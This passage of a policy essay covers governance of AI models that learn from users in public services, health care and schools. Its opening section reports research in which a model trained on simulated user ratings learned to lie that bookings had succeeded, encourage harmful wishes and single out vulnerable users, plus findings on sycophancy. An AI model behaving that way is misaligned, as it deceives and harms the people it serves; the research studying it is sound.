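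*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such learning could change a model's behaviour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and let it talk to users simulated by other AI models. After each round, they trained it to produce more replies like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated, then repeated the process with the new version. The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings.

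| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Hearing no mention of an error they could not see | To lie that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience soon afterwards | To leave out the drawbacks |
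| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In another experiment, on therapy-style talk, only 2% of users rewarded harmful support. The model learned to recognise them from background details, such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and behaved properly with everyone else. If a city checked 50 random conversations with such a model, there would be about a 36% chance that none involved a vulnerable user.

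The remedies worked poorly. Even when examples of safe behaviour made up as much as 75% of the training data, the model remained harmful, although it did better on standard safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but in the booking experiment it led the model to stop lying about bookings and start discouraging people from making them, which would be harder to notice.

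The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the results can't show how often real residents would do so. But even a user who wasn't gullible could have rewarded a failed booking, because users couldn't see that it had failed. Residents similarly can't see whether a chatbot has misread the eligibility rules.

### Newer evidence on flattery

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, late 2026) concludes that developers' choices of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than people's preferences do. The researchers tested three open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After the stage in which a model learns to imitate chosen answers, every score was already at least 92% as high as after the next stage, which trains on comparisons between better and worse answers. That next stage raised the score in only four of nine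 cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

It is less clear how much sycophancy models show from the start. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that models rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected after the first stage of training, while all the later versions sometimes did. After that first stage, Yang and colleagues' models scored between 59% and 78% on a test of much the same behaviour. The difference may come from the tests, since models at this stage have not yet learned to hold a conversation.

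*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements and found only a weak preference for agreeable answers, mostly where agreement was appropriate. But the collections differed when a user made a wrong claim about a moral or personal matter. People in one collection preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while those in another, which sampled people from five countries to capture diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The choice of people therefore matters, and the instructions they receive may matter too.

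Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found two ways a model can become more agreeable without people rating its answers. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, so a city that gave its chatbot a resident's file to personalise the answers might make it more flattering without any training. In another experiment, an AI judge scored a model's answers during training. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the marking scheme emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when it played them down.

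These studies show that a city can't avoid flattery just by ignoring ratings. They didn't test repeated training on the reactions of a service's own users, so they don't show that such training is safe.

### A benefits chatbot trained on satisfaction

Suppose 100 residents ask whether they can claim the rent supplement, and 60 of them qualify. Half of those told "yes" give the answer a thumbs up, and so do 10% of those told "no".

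Correct answers: 60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.1 = 34 thumbs up

"Yes" to everyone: 100 × 0.5 = 50 thumbs up

Training on ratings would favour the second chatbot. The 40 people it misled would find out too late to change the ratings. In health care, the same training would favour a chatbot that tells a worried patient her chest pain is nothing serious, and some of the patients it harmed would never complain.

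The city could instead train on caseworkers' corrections, or wait for the final decision on each claim and reward answers that matched it. Either would improve accuracy, but official decisions contain mistakes too, and a chatbot trained to match them would repeat the mistakes that nobody had appealed. Residents' satisfaction is still useful for judging whether they understood an answer, as long as somebody else checks whether it was right.

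### The vendor and the state

A public body can try to overrule a vendor's choices by contract. Under the March draft of GSA's AI clause for the US government, a model "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but the vendor did not have to retrain the model or change its weights. The vendor might therefore have had to switch off a filter or delete an instruction from the model's prompt, but could have left in place a refusal that the model learned in training.

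The draft also set out "Unbiased AI Principles", which Crowell & Moring trace to a July 2025 executive order. The model had to be truthful and nonpartisan, and could not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The draft gave no other examples, so vendors would have had to guess what else counted as dogma.

In June, GSA limited the government's licence to commercially available features, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA also reworded the principles to cover fine-tuning and system prompts, according to the law firm Venable (2026). They would then have applied to the product vendor's adjustments as well as the developer's original training. Large technology companies objected to the principles, as Will reported in August.

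The version that took effect in October mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Will reports that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and admit uncertainty. The government can still run automated tests for bias, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It can also suspend the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. If the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor pays no more than 25% of the order's value towards removing the model.

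According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft would let the government run its tests unannounced and keep the questions secret unless it cited bias as a reason for acting against the contractor. Secrecy stops vendors from training a model to pass the test, but it also keeps the public from seeing what the government counts as bias.

GSA ended up asking less of vendors and giving the government more freedom to stop using their models. But suspending a model doesn't change how it behaves, and an agency will hesitate to suspend one if it has no replacement ready.

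### Anthropic and the Pentagon

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause just after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls it. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

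Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human supervision. It also warned that existing law did not account for AI's ability to combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that the law already limited what it could do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. When they failed to agree, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

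The courts have divided over the designation, which the government made under two laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

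The majority's concern could apply to any vendor that hosts and updates a model. A benefits ministry could reasonably use the same argument to justify running its own copy, because a vendor can change a hosted chatbot overnight. But residents might sometimes want a vendor to be able to refuse a ministry's request. If a ministry wanted to search residents' questions for signs of fraud, a vendor's policy against it could protect them, although they would have no say in that policy either.

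### Rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act sets rules for continued learning only in systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. A chatbot that only explains benefit rules would probably not count as high-risk, but one that assessed a particular person's claim could.

Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect what the system learns next. For example, if a chatbot wrongly tells working students that they don't qualify, fewer of them will apply. The city will then have fewer successful student applications to train the next version on, and that version may repeat the mistake with more confidence.

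A high-risk system needs an assessment before it goes into use and another after any "substantial modification". Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider, usually the company that developed the system, planned and documented at the first assessment. This lets a system keep learning within limits set in advance. But for benefits systems the provider does the assessment itself, so an outside body may never check those limits.

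Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a council that substantially modifies a high-risk system, perhaps by fine-tuning it in a way the vendor hadn't planned, becomes its provider and takes on the provider's legal duties. The original provider must generally give the council information and technical access. Even with that help, a small council might decide to leave the model alone to avoid those duties.

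These rules were due to apply to benefits systems from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical AI in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its product. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

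A hypothetical software product looks for pneumonia on adults' chest X-rays. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it twice a year on new X-rays from the same types of scanner. A new version must find at least 92% of the pneumonia cases in a fixed test set and raise a false alarm on no more than 10% of healthy patients.

| Proposed change | Result | Can the manufacturer release it under the plan? |
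|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new adult X-rays | Finds 94%, with 9% false alarms | Yes |
| Retrain on new adult X-rays | Finds 95%, with 12% false alarms | No, because it fails the plan's own test |
| Extend the software to children | Finds 94%, with 9% false alarms | No, because the plan covers only adults |

This is a stronger check than GSA's rule that contractors report harmful changes within seven days of finding them, because somebody has to test each version before patients depend on it. But it suits tasks with clear right answers better than open-ended conversation. It also covers only medical devices, which usually excludes software that only drafts a clinician's notes. The manufacturer writes the plan and the FDA reviews it, so patients have no formal part in deciding whether missed cases or false alarms matter more.

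### Public input into prompts and principles

Residents could have more influence over a chatbot's instructions than over its weights. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes that communities maintain a shared collection of prompts for public services. Each prompt would have a record of who wrote it, which values it was meant to serve and how it had changed. At present, the vendor often controls the prompt and the public body has no record of how it shaped an answer.

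Mushkani describes three levels of control. In an open collection, any registered contributor can propose a prompt. In a curated one, maintainers review each proposal and make sure the collection represents different groups. The third level adds a veto, which lets designated community organisations block a harmful prompt pending a time-limited review.

In a pilot, community groups in a large North American city wrote 443 prompts, which Mushkani expanded to 3,317 with paraphrases and new scenarios. One model then judged 50 short cases about streets and public spaces. It proposed a compromise in 24% of cases with a prompt written by one author, and in about half with prompts from the collections. Twelve people from six groups rated how acceptable the answers were to their group on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.35 with the single author's prompt, 4.92 with the curated collection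 and 5.48 when a veto was added. However, the groups' ratings varied more with the veto than with curation alone.

Mushkani acknowledges that the pilot was too small to show how well this would work elsewhere. Compromise is also a poor goal for many public services, since a working student either qualifies for rent support or doesn't. Residents' views are more useful on questions such as how bluntly to deliver bad news or when to offer a caseworker. Some critics would keep prompts secret because attackers could use them to manipulate the chatbot. Mushkani suggests publishing each prompt's history while restricting access to its text, but residents would find it harder to object to a prompt they couldn't read.

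In 2023, Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI to involve the public in training. It and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The organisers kept the statements with broad support across groups with different opinions and turned them into a set of principles. Anthropic then trained a small model to judge and improve its answers by those principles, and trained another on principles its own staff had written.

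The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for Claude 3. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some of its published rules for model behaviour in response. In both cases, the company decided which of the public's views to adopt.

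### What each party can change

| Party | Weights | Prompt | Filters | Choice of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's developer | Trains them | Can add instructions for all customers on its own service | Can add or remove them on its own service | Decides which versions to offer and when to retire them |
| Product vendor | Can fine-tune if the developer allows it | Usually writes it | Can add its own | Picks the base model |
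| Public body | Can fine-tune its own copy or an open model | Can edit it if the contract gives access | Can check answers before residents see them | Chooses at purchase; can suspend the model if the contract allows |
| Regulator | Can require tests or block some changes | Can require changes that the law demands | Can require safeguards | Can keep some products off the market |
| Residents | Supply ratings and corrections that others select | Can propose changes if the city has a prompt commons | Can report faults | Can vote the council out or avoid the chatbot |

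A city that can't change the weights can still control which versions its residents use. It could borrow the FDA's approach and let the vendor retrain the chatbot each month, as long as every new version passes an agreed test. The test might contain 500 questions, some written by tenants' groups and organisations for survivors of domestic abuse. The new version would have to answer at least as many correctly as the version the city first approved, and refer every case involving violence to a caseworker. If it failed, the vendor would have to keep the old version running, even if residents had liked the new one in a trial.

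## Hospitals: do contracts and opt-outs hold in practice?

A contract can require a vendor to test each new version of a model or forbid it to train on people's conversations. But the vendor runs the servers, so the customer may never find out if the vendor breaks the terms. Hospitals have more experience of this problem than councils because they have shared patients' records with technology companies for more than a decade, relying on contracts, notices, opt-outs and doctors' supervision to limit what the companies did with them.

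AI scribes can learn most directly from patients. A scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts a note, which the clinician corrects and signs. A vendor that keeps the recording, the draft and the corrected note from a visit has a ready-made training example.

### What a scribe's supplier may do in England

Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, published in March 2026, the hospital should be the data controller when its clinicians use a scribe to care for patients. It has to decide why and how the supplier handles the data, and set out clear instructions on storage and deletion in an agreement. A supplier that decides "some or a significant portion" of the means and purposes may become a joint controller and share legal responsibility with the hospital.

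Suppose a hospital tells its supplier to delete recordings after seven days. The supplier is a processor as long as it follows that instruction. If the contract instead lets the supplier decide how long to keep recordings for comparing new versions of its software, the hospital and supplier may be joint controllers. The hospital would then share responsibility for decisions it had left to the supplier.

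NHS England tells hospitals to ensure that suppliers do not use patient data "for purposes beyond the care of the individual". Its guidance doesn't mention product improvement by name, but training a commercial model on one patient's consultation so that it works better for others is such a purpose. This default is stricter than GSA's, which let an official authorise other uses in writing. However, the guidance mixes legal requirements with good practice, so a hospital that signed weaker terms would not necessarily break the law.

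The rule is less clear about quality checks. NHS England allows hospitals to keep recordings longer if they need them to monitor a scribe's safety and accuracy. If the checks show that the scribe keeps getting a drug's name wrong, the supplier will want to correct the fault for all its customers. The contract should therefore state whether the supplier may use the recordings to fix it, or only a description of the fault.

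This guidance would also not be enough for a hospital that wanted to fine-tune its own copy of the model. Clinicians can use a scribe without asking for explicit consent because the law of confidentiality treats patients as agreeing to uses of their information that support their own care. Training a model for future patients goes beyond that care, so the hospital would need another legal justification, such as explicit consent.

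Once a clinician has signed the note, the hospital can usually delete the recording and transcript. Deleting them protects patients better than a promise not to train, because a supplier can't train on recordings it no longer has. But it also makes clinicians' corrections less useful. Jeong and colleagues had to compare edited notes with the model's input to find changes that the input did not support, which a hospital can't do after deleting the input.

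### What patients hear before they agree

Clinicians in England must tell patients about the scribe at the start of a session, at least while the technology is unfamiliar. A hospital can sometimes override a patient's objection under data protection law, but under the separate law of confidentiality the clinician cannot use the scribe if the patient refuses. A refusal applies only from the time it is made. England's national data opt-out does not apply to a scribe used for a patient's own care, so patients who have opted out must still tell the clinician if they don't want it used.

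Patients' comfort with an AI scribe depends heavily on what they are told about it. HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* describes a study of 18 clinicians and 103 patients at an American academic health centre. About 75% of the patients were comfortable with a scribe. The share rose to 82% after they received basic information, but fell to 55% after they learned about the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement. With so few patients, the last figure could easily be ten points too high or too low, but the drop is still large. A hospital can therefore get more patients to agree by telling them less about the vendor, but their consent is then less meaningful.

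The study also found that patients were more likely to censor themselves when discussing mental health, sexual health or illegal activity. Recording may therefore lead some of them to leave out something their doctor needs to know, even if the vendor never trains on the recordings.

### Checking whether a supplier has trained on the recordings

A hospital can't tell from its notes whether the supplier has trained on its recordings. Suppliers certify themselves for the national register, which listed 19 companies according to HTN, but NHS England expects each organisation to assess its chosen product independently. Smaller practices may struggle to do more than read the supplier's documents.

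A hospital could ask for the right to inspect records of the data used to train each version of the model. It could also stage a few consultations that mention an invented drug name, then check months later whether the scribe spells the name correctly for a different customer. A correct spelling would suggest that the supplier had trained on the staged recordings, but a misspelling would prove little, because models lose much of the detail in their training data.

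### Lawsuits over Abridge

American patients have begun to sue over the use of scribes. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The plaintiffs allege that the hospital let Abridge, the scribe's supplier, transfer recordings to its own servers and use them to improve its products. They also allege that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent and, in some cases, left out details about training. The parent who first sued has two children who received care there, including mental health care, and claims that nobody mentioned the scribe.

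The plaintiffs want the court to stop the hospital from using the scribe and to award damages. The hospital told Van Alstin that it "strongly" disputes the allegations and said its technology is secure and complies with HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

Compliance with HIPAA would not show whether Abridge trained on the recordings. HIPAA lets a hospital authorise a vendor, by contract, to remove identifying details from patient data. Once those details are removed, the law no longer restricts how the vendor uses the data. A vendor could therefore train on de-identified transcripts of children's consultations without breaking HIPAA. Recordings are harder to de-identify because the law's standard list of details to remove includes voice prints. What Abridge may do with the data depends largely on its contract with the hospital, and patients rarely see such contracts unless a lawsuit makes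 them public.

Patients of Allegheny Health Network in Pittsburgh have brought a class action under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, according to *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026). That law generally requires everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording, while Ohio's generally requires only one person to agree, who could be the clinician. The same AI scribe, used in the same way, could therefore break the wiretapping law in Pennsylvania but not in Ohio.

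The Allegheny case also includes a claim of unjust enrichment, the legal principle that someone who unfairly gains at another person's expense should give up the gain. Of the claims in these cases, this one bears most directly on who should benefit from an improved model. If the claim succeeded, a court would still have to estimate how much one patient's recording had added to Abridge's product, and the available methods are unreliable.

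In November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group that also used Abridge. He alleged that a clinic recorded his visit without asking him, and that his medical notes nevertheless included a statement that he had agreed. He also alleged that Sharp told him it could not immediately delete the recording from the vendor's servers. California, like Pennsylvania, generally requires everyone's agreement to record a confidential conversation. If a scribe or a template can add a consent statement to every note, that statement doesn't show that anyone asked the patient.

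These are allegations, and the Dayton and Allegheny cases are too recent for the courts to have tested them. If they are true, patients in all three places were not properly notified. The contracts may still have worked as the hospitals and Abridge intended, since a contract between two organisations can permit a use that patients don't know about.

Patients may also find it hard to get the evidence. In 2026, a Washington judge ruled that patients had no right to the recordings their doctors' scribes had made. The American Medical Association reports that the judge regarded the audio as administrative and compared it to handwritten notes. That comparison suits a recording that a clinic deletes once the note is finished, but it fits poorly if a vendor keeps the recording to train a product, because companies don't build products from doctors' handwritten notes. In England, a patient can ask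 for a copy while the recording still exists, and the hospital must then pause its deletion.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free

Britain had already argued about the line between caring for patients and developing a product. In 2015, the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, began sharing the records of about 1.6 million patients with DeepMind, Google's AI company. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warned clinicians when a patient might have a serious kidney injury. The trust treated the data sharing as part of patients' care, but DeepMind also used the records to test Streams, and most of the patients would never need the app.

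In 2017, the ICO found that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because it had not told patients enough. The ICO did not fine the trust but required it to commit to changes. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results and was not a learning model. The contract limited what DeepMind could do, but the main failure was that patients weren't told about the arrangement and so had no chance to object.

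A patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had shared. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024, largely because the patients' circumstances differed too much for the court to treat them as one group. Patients in England might each be owed a small sum for the use of their data in training, but they would face the same difficulty if they sued together.

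### Foresight: a model no company could take away

The NHS was much more careful to keep companies away from Foresight, a model that predicts a patient's next medical event from their medical history. *Foresight* (2022) describes the original version, which learned from the records of two London NHS trusts and a public American dataset. Researchers at University College London and King's College London then trained a national version on records of about 57 million people in England.

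The national records covered more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, between November 2018 and December 2023. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data and the trained model stay inside its Secure Data Environment, a computer system where approved researchers can work on records without removing them. Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided computing power but had no access to the data, the model or its outputs. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a presentation on the project, adds that the companies could not influence the research questions.

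This part of the arrangement seems to have held. Even medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO by one of the project's strongest critics, notes that NHS England had refused all requests to remove the model. Control of the machines made the limit on companies easier to enforce than it would have been through a contract clause.

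The dispute was about the purpose of the training. The records included data that family doctors (GPs) had shared for Covid-19 research, and the researchers' presentation marked it as available only for that purpose. But medConfidential quotes a May 2025 announcement that the model would predict events such as heart attacks and new diagnoses. A model of the after-effects of Covid-19 might reasonably predict heart attacks too, but the doctors who had supplied the data wanted to know whether the training still counted as Covid research.

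GPs' representatives had not known that the project was using the data. A joint committee of GPs' organisations asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the Royal College of GPs, said on June 4, 2025 that doctors wanted "to be sure data isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). NHS England paused the project (HSJ, *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*).

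### How Foresight got past the reviewers

NHS England normally sends requests for data to an independent advisory group, and requests for GP data to a second group that includes doctors' representatives. medConfidential found no mention of the Foresight model in either group's minutes. The project had instead gone through a board at Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that supports research with health records. That board approved new projects under a broader programme on heart disease and Covid-19, which began in 2020.

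An umbrella approval like this saves time in an emergency, but it also lets later projects drift from the original purpose without anyone outside the programme noticing. After the pause, NHS England ended the separate process and sent HDR UK's pending projects to its own advisers, who at first did not support most of them. The source for this, medConfidential, is openly hostile but cites published minutes. HDR UK maintained that Foresight was Covid research and had gone through a proper approval process.

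The opt-outs protected patients only partly. People who had refused to let their GP share records were left out of the GP data, but that refusal did not cover hospital visits or vaccinations, according to ZME Science. The national data opt-out should have covered more, but NHS England did not apply it, because of an exception for the pandemic. medConfidential accepts that the exception was legitimate for real Covid projects. A patient who had used both opt-outs could therefore still have had her hospital record in the training data.

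Removing names did not fully solve this problem. NHS England replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code, but kept the events in each person's history linked. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. That combination of dates is almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knew the dates and had access to the data could find the rest of her history. The ICO's guidance treats data of this kind as personal data.

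### Where Foresight stands now

NHS England still describes the Foresight project as paused. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (late 2026), medConfidential writes that nobody has submitted Foresight for approval since the pause. The researchers published a paper about it in August 2026. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, they had trained several versions and run some first evaluations by the time of the pause, but had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment. Outsiders therefore have no checked results to judge the model's performance by.

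The ICO investigated after a complaint from the British Medical Association (BMA). According to medConfidential, it concluded that NHS England was the controller and HDR UK was not. medConfidential disputes this, noting that the August paper tells people who want access to the data to contact HDR UK first. That is weak evidence, since an organisation can receive applications without deciding them. HDR UK's role in approving projects is a better argument. The ICO has not made its reasoning easy to check. Its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it.

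medConfidential reports that the government ended the Covid-only limit in 2026 by issuing a new direction that allows other uses of the GP data. Ministers may have good reasons to let researchers study cancer or dementia with records the NHS already holds. But patients and doctors had accepted the collection in an emergency on narrower terms, and a later government was able to change those terms.

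### Doctors as gatekeepers

GPs could challenge Foresight because they had legal standing. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each practice in England is the controller of its own patients' records, and its partners decide which voluntary requests for data to accept. A few informed representatives stopped a project that 57 million patients could not have stopped individually, but they acted only after the researchers had trained the model. Gatekeepers who first learn about a model when it launches can prevent further use but can't undo the training.

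In May 2026, the BMA used the same power in a different dispute. Tonkin (2026), in *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*, reports that the BMA asked practices to stop honouring voluntary agreements to share data for purposes other than patients' care, and to forward new requests to the BMA. Almost 17,000 GPs had voted against a new national contract, which the government then imposed. The BMA wanted to show ministers how much they depended on GPs' data.

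Palantir did not trigger the action, although Katie Bramall, who chairs the BMA's committee for GPs in England, mentioned organisations "whose values may not align with the NHS". The action was lawful, and the BMA said it would not affect patient care, but it shows that doctors have interests of their own. A GP who withholds records to win a better contract may be holding back research that her patients support, and might release the records once the dispute ends.

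Ali also describes a proposal to move control over patient records from clinicians to politicians. The change would simplify national projects and prevent pay or workload disputes from interrupting them. But it would also remove the gatekeeper that worked in the Foresight case, so patients would depend more on NHS England's own reviewers.

### Palantir: what the paperwork left out

Palantir's Federated Data Platform connects records that hospitals keep in different systems, for example to schedule operations. The platform is not a model that learns from patients, but its contract is useful evidence because it is large and under intense public scrutiny, and because hospitals that buy learning models will need the same protections.

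In *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, Powell (2026) explains that each participating hospital trust controls the data in its own version of the platform, while NHS England runs a national one. NHS England has said that the contract allows Palantir to handle data only on the NHS's instructions and not for its own purposes. Training a product for other customers would be one of Palantir's own purposes, so those terms should forbid it even without a separate clause on AI. The public could not easily confirm this at first because NHS England blacked out much of the contract it published in December 2023.

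In July 2026, NHS England admitted that it had misdescribed who could see patient data. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Palantir's staff can view identifiable records in part of the platform. NHS England had not disclosed this in its data protection impact assessment, the document that sets out who will handle personal data and what could go wrong. It corrected the error after questions from the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, and apologised "for any confusion this has caused".

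Engineers sometimes need to see real records to fix a fault, so access by a supplier's staff is not evidence that the supplier trained a model on those records. The supplier may have kept to the contract throughout. But the public did not get accurate notice, because anyone who read the assessment to decide whether to object was relying on a false description. Patients also could not use the national opt-out to keep their records off the platform. An official with a statutory role exposed the error by asking about it, more than two years after the contract began.

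### A break clause that came too late

The contract started in March 2024 with a first term of three years, and the NHS could extend it in stages to a total of seven. The NHS could therefore have left in March 2027, provided it told the supplier by December 2026. Two parliamentary committees recommended that it leave. NHS England and Palantir said the contract included safeguards against dependence on one supplier.

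Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the government's review concluded that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive. On November 16, 2026, the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would run for two more years, to March 2029. EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS* reports that the government said it needed the extension to protect continuity of care.

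When ministers reviewed the break clause, four months was too little time to use it without disrupting hospitals, but the NHS had known the break date since it signed the contract. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the NHS now plans to start looking for the next supplier in late 2027. That is roughly 15 to 18 months before the contract ends. On the same timetable, the NHS would have had to start in late 2025 to be ready to leave in March 2027.

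Palantir can bid for the next contract, but the Doctors' Association UK, a campaigning group, wants it out of the NHS altogether (DAUK, *Palantir*, 2026). The group has signed a statement calling for an exit plan now, before the NHS picks a replacement. Such a plan would also help a hospital negotiate with a supplier it hoped to keep.

For a scribe that had learned from a hospital's own clinicians, the plan would have to start with the data. The hospital would need to keep enough corrected notes to train and test a replacement, while deleting recordings early enough to protect patients. It could ask a small group of patients for explicit permission to keep their recordings as a test set. Well before the hospital had to decide whether to leave its current supplier, a new supplier's scribe could draft notes from those recordings, and clinicians could compare the drafts with the notes they had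 signed.

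## Schools: who can agree on a pupil's behalf?

A pupil has less choice than a patient, who can ask her doctor to switch off an AI scribe and still get treated. The law requires the pupil to be educated, and her teacher decides which software the class uses. She may also be too young to give valid consent. If a vendor wants to improve a model with her questions, somebody else has to agree for her. That could be her parents, her school or the lawmakers who decide what schools may do with pupils' data.

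### Denmark: teaching tools and product development

In 2019, a Danish father found his eight-year-old son's name and school on YouTube. A friend had posted a message there from the boy's school computer, according to The Local's *Danish municipalities failed to protect kids' data on school laptops* (2024). The father complained to Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, which began examining what Google received when pupils used its Chromebooks and Workspace for Education software.

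In July 2022 the regulator banned Workspace in the schools of Elsinore, the family's municipality, until the municipality had assessed the risks and brought its use into line with the GDPR. The EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* notes that the regulator expected many of its conclusions to apply elsewhere. The regulator suspended the ban that September, and by late October it had ordered Elsinore and 52 other municipalities to establish what data they were sending and what Google did with it.

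KL, the municipalities' association, did not give a full answer until June 2023, with 32 annexes. Google was a processor for the documents pupils wrote in Workspace, and it committed not to use them to improve its products. But it was the controller for records of how pupils used the software, and for everything in the Chrome browser and Chrome OS, the laptops' operating system. The municipalities had no contract with Google for Chrome or Chrome OS. Google's general terms of service applied instead, and for Chrome OS those terms were between Google and each pupil, along with the parents.

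In Datatilsynet's *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024), the decision of January 30, 2024, the regulator went through Google's purposes.

| Google's purpose | Could municipalities pass on pupils' data for it? |
|---|---|
| Delivering the services | Yes |
| Improving their security and reliability | Yes |
| Communicating with municipalities and meeting legal obligations | Yes |
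| Maintaining and improving Workspace for Education, Chrome OS and Chrome | No |
| Measuring the performance of Chrome OS and Chrome | No |
| Developing new features and services in Chrome OS and Chrome | No |

KL had argued that Danish law expects schools to use computers in every subject, and that these tools would go out of date if suppliers could not learn from how people used them. It also wanted to treat product development as Google's own further use of the data, separate from the municipalities' decision to share it. Datatilsynet agreed that schools need modern tools and have wide discretion over how to teach. But the municipalities knew about all of Google's purposes when they passed on the data, so they needed a legal basis for every one. The relevant parts of the school act dated from 1993, and nothing in them suggested that parliament had meant suppliers to use pupils' data to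 develop their products.

Two facts counted especially against the municipalities. The improvements benefited products that Google offers to everyone, and the data came from children who had to use them. Google explained that its engineers studied general patterns and had no interest in individual pupils. The regulator accepted that this made the intrusion smaller but still found no legal basis for it.

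A vendor that trained a general language model on pupils' conversations would have a weaker case than Google did, because a conversation reveals much more than a record of which features a pupil opened. A company that sells its tutor only to schools could argue that it isn't using pupils to strengthen a general product. That argument might fail too, since the regulator also ruled out using the data to improve Workspace for Education.

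The regulator suggested three ways to comply. The municipalities could stop the flow of data, Google could stop using the data for the disputed purposes, or parliament could pass a clear law allowing those purposes. It urged lawmakers to decide how far citizens should have to share their data with companies as part of the "social contract". A parliament could reasonably decide that pupils should help improve the tools they use, but it would have to do so openly.

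KL and Google chose the second way. According to the justice minister's answer to parliament, *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 211 (Alm. del)* (Justitsministeriet, 2024), Google agreed in June 2024 to stop using the data for its own derived purposes, and the regulator accepted this on July 10. By the minister's account, Google can still process the data to run and secure the services, though DK Nyt's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning* (2024) describes a broader promise to stop collecting or using pupils' data.

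Under the regulator's conditions, a municipality must be able to stop the processing if the supplier changes the service or the terms so that they no longer comply. It must also be able to explain to pupils and parents who does what with the data, which would be hard with a chatbot whose model changes every few weeks. In Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Dina Raabjerg (KF)* (2024), the digital minister said the same three solutions could guide other public IT systems.

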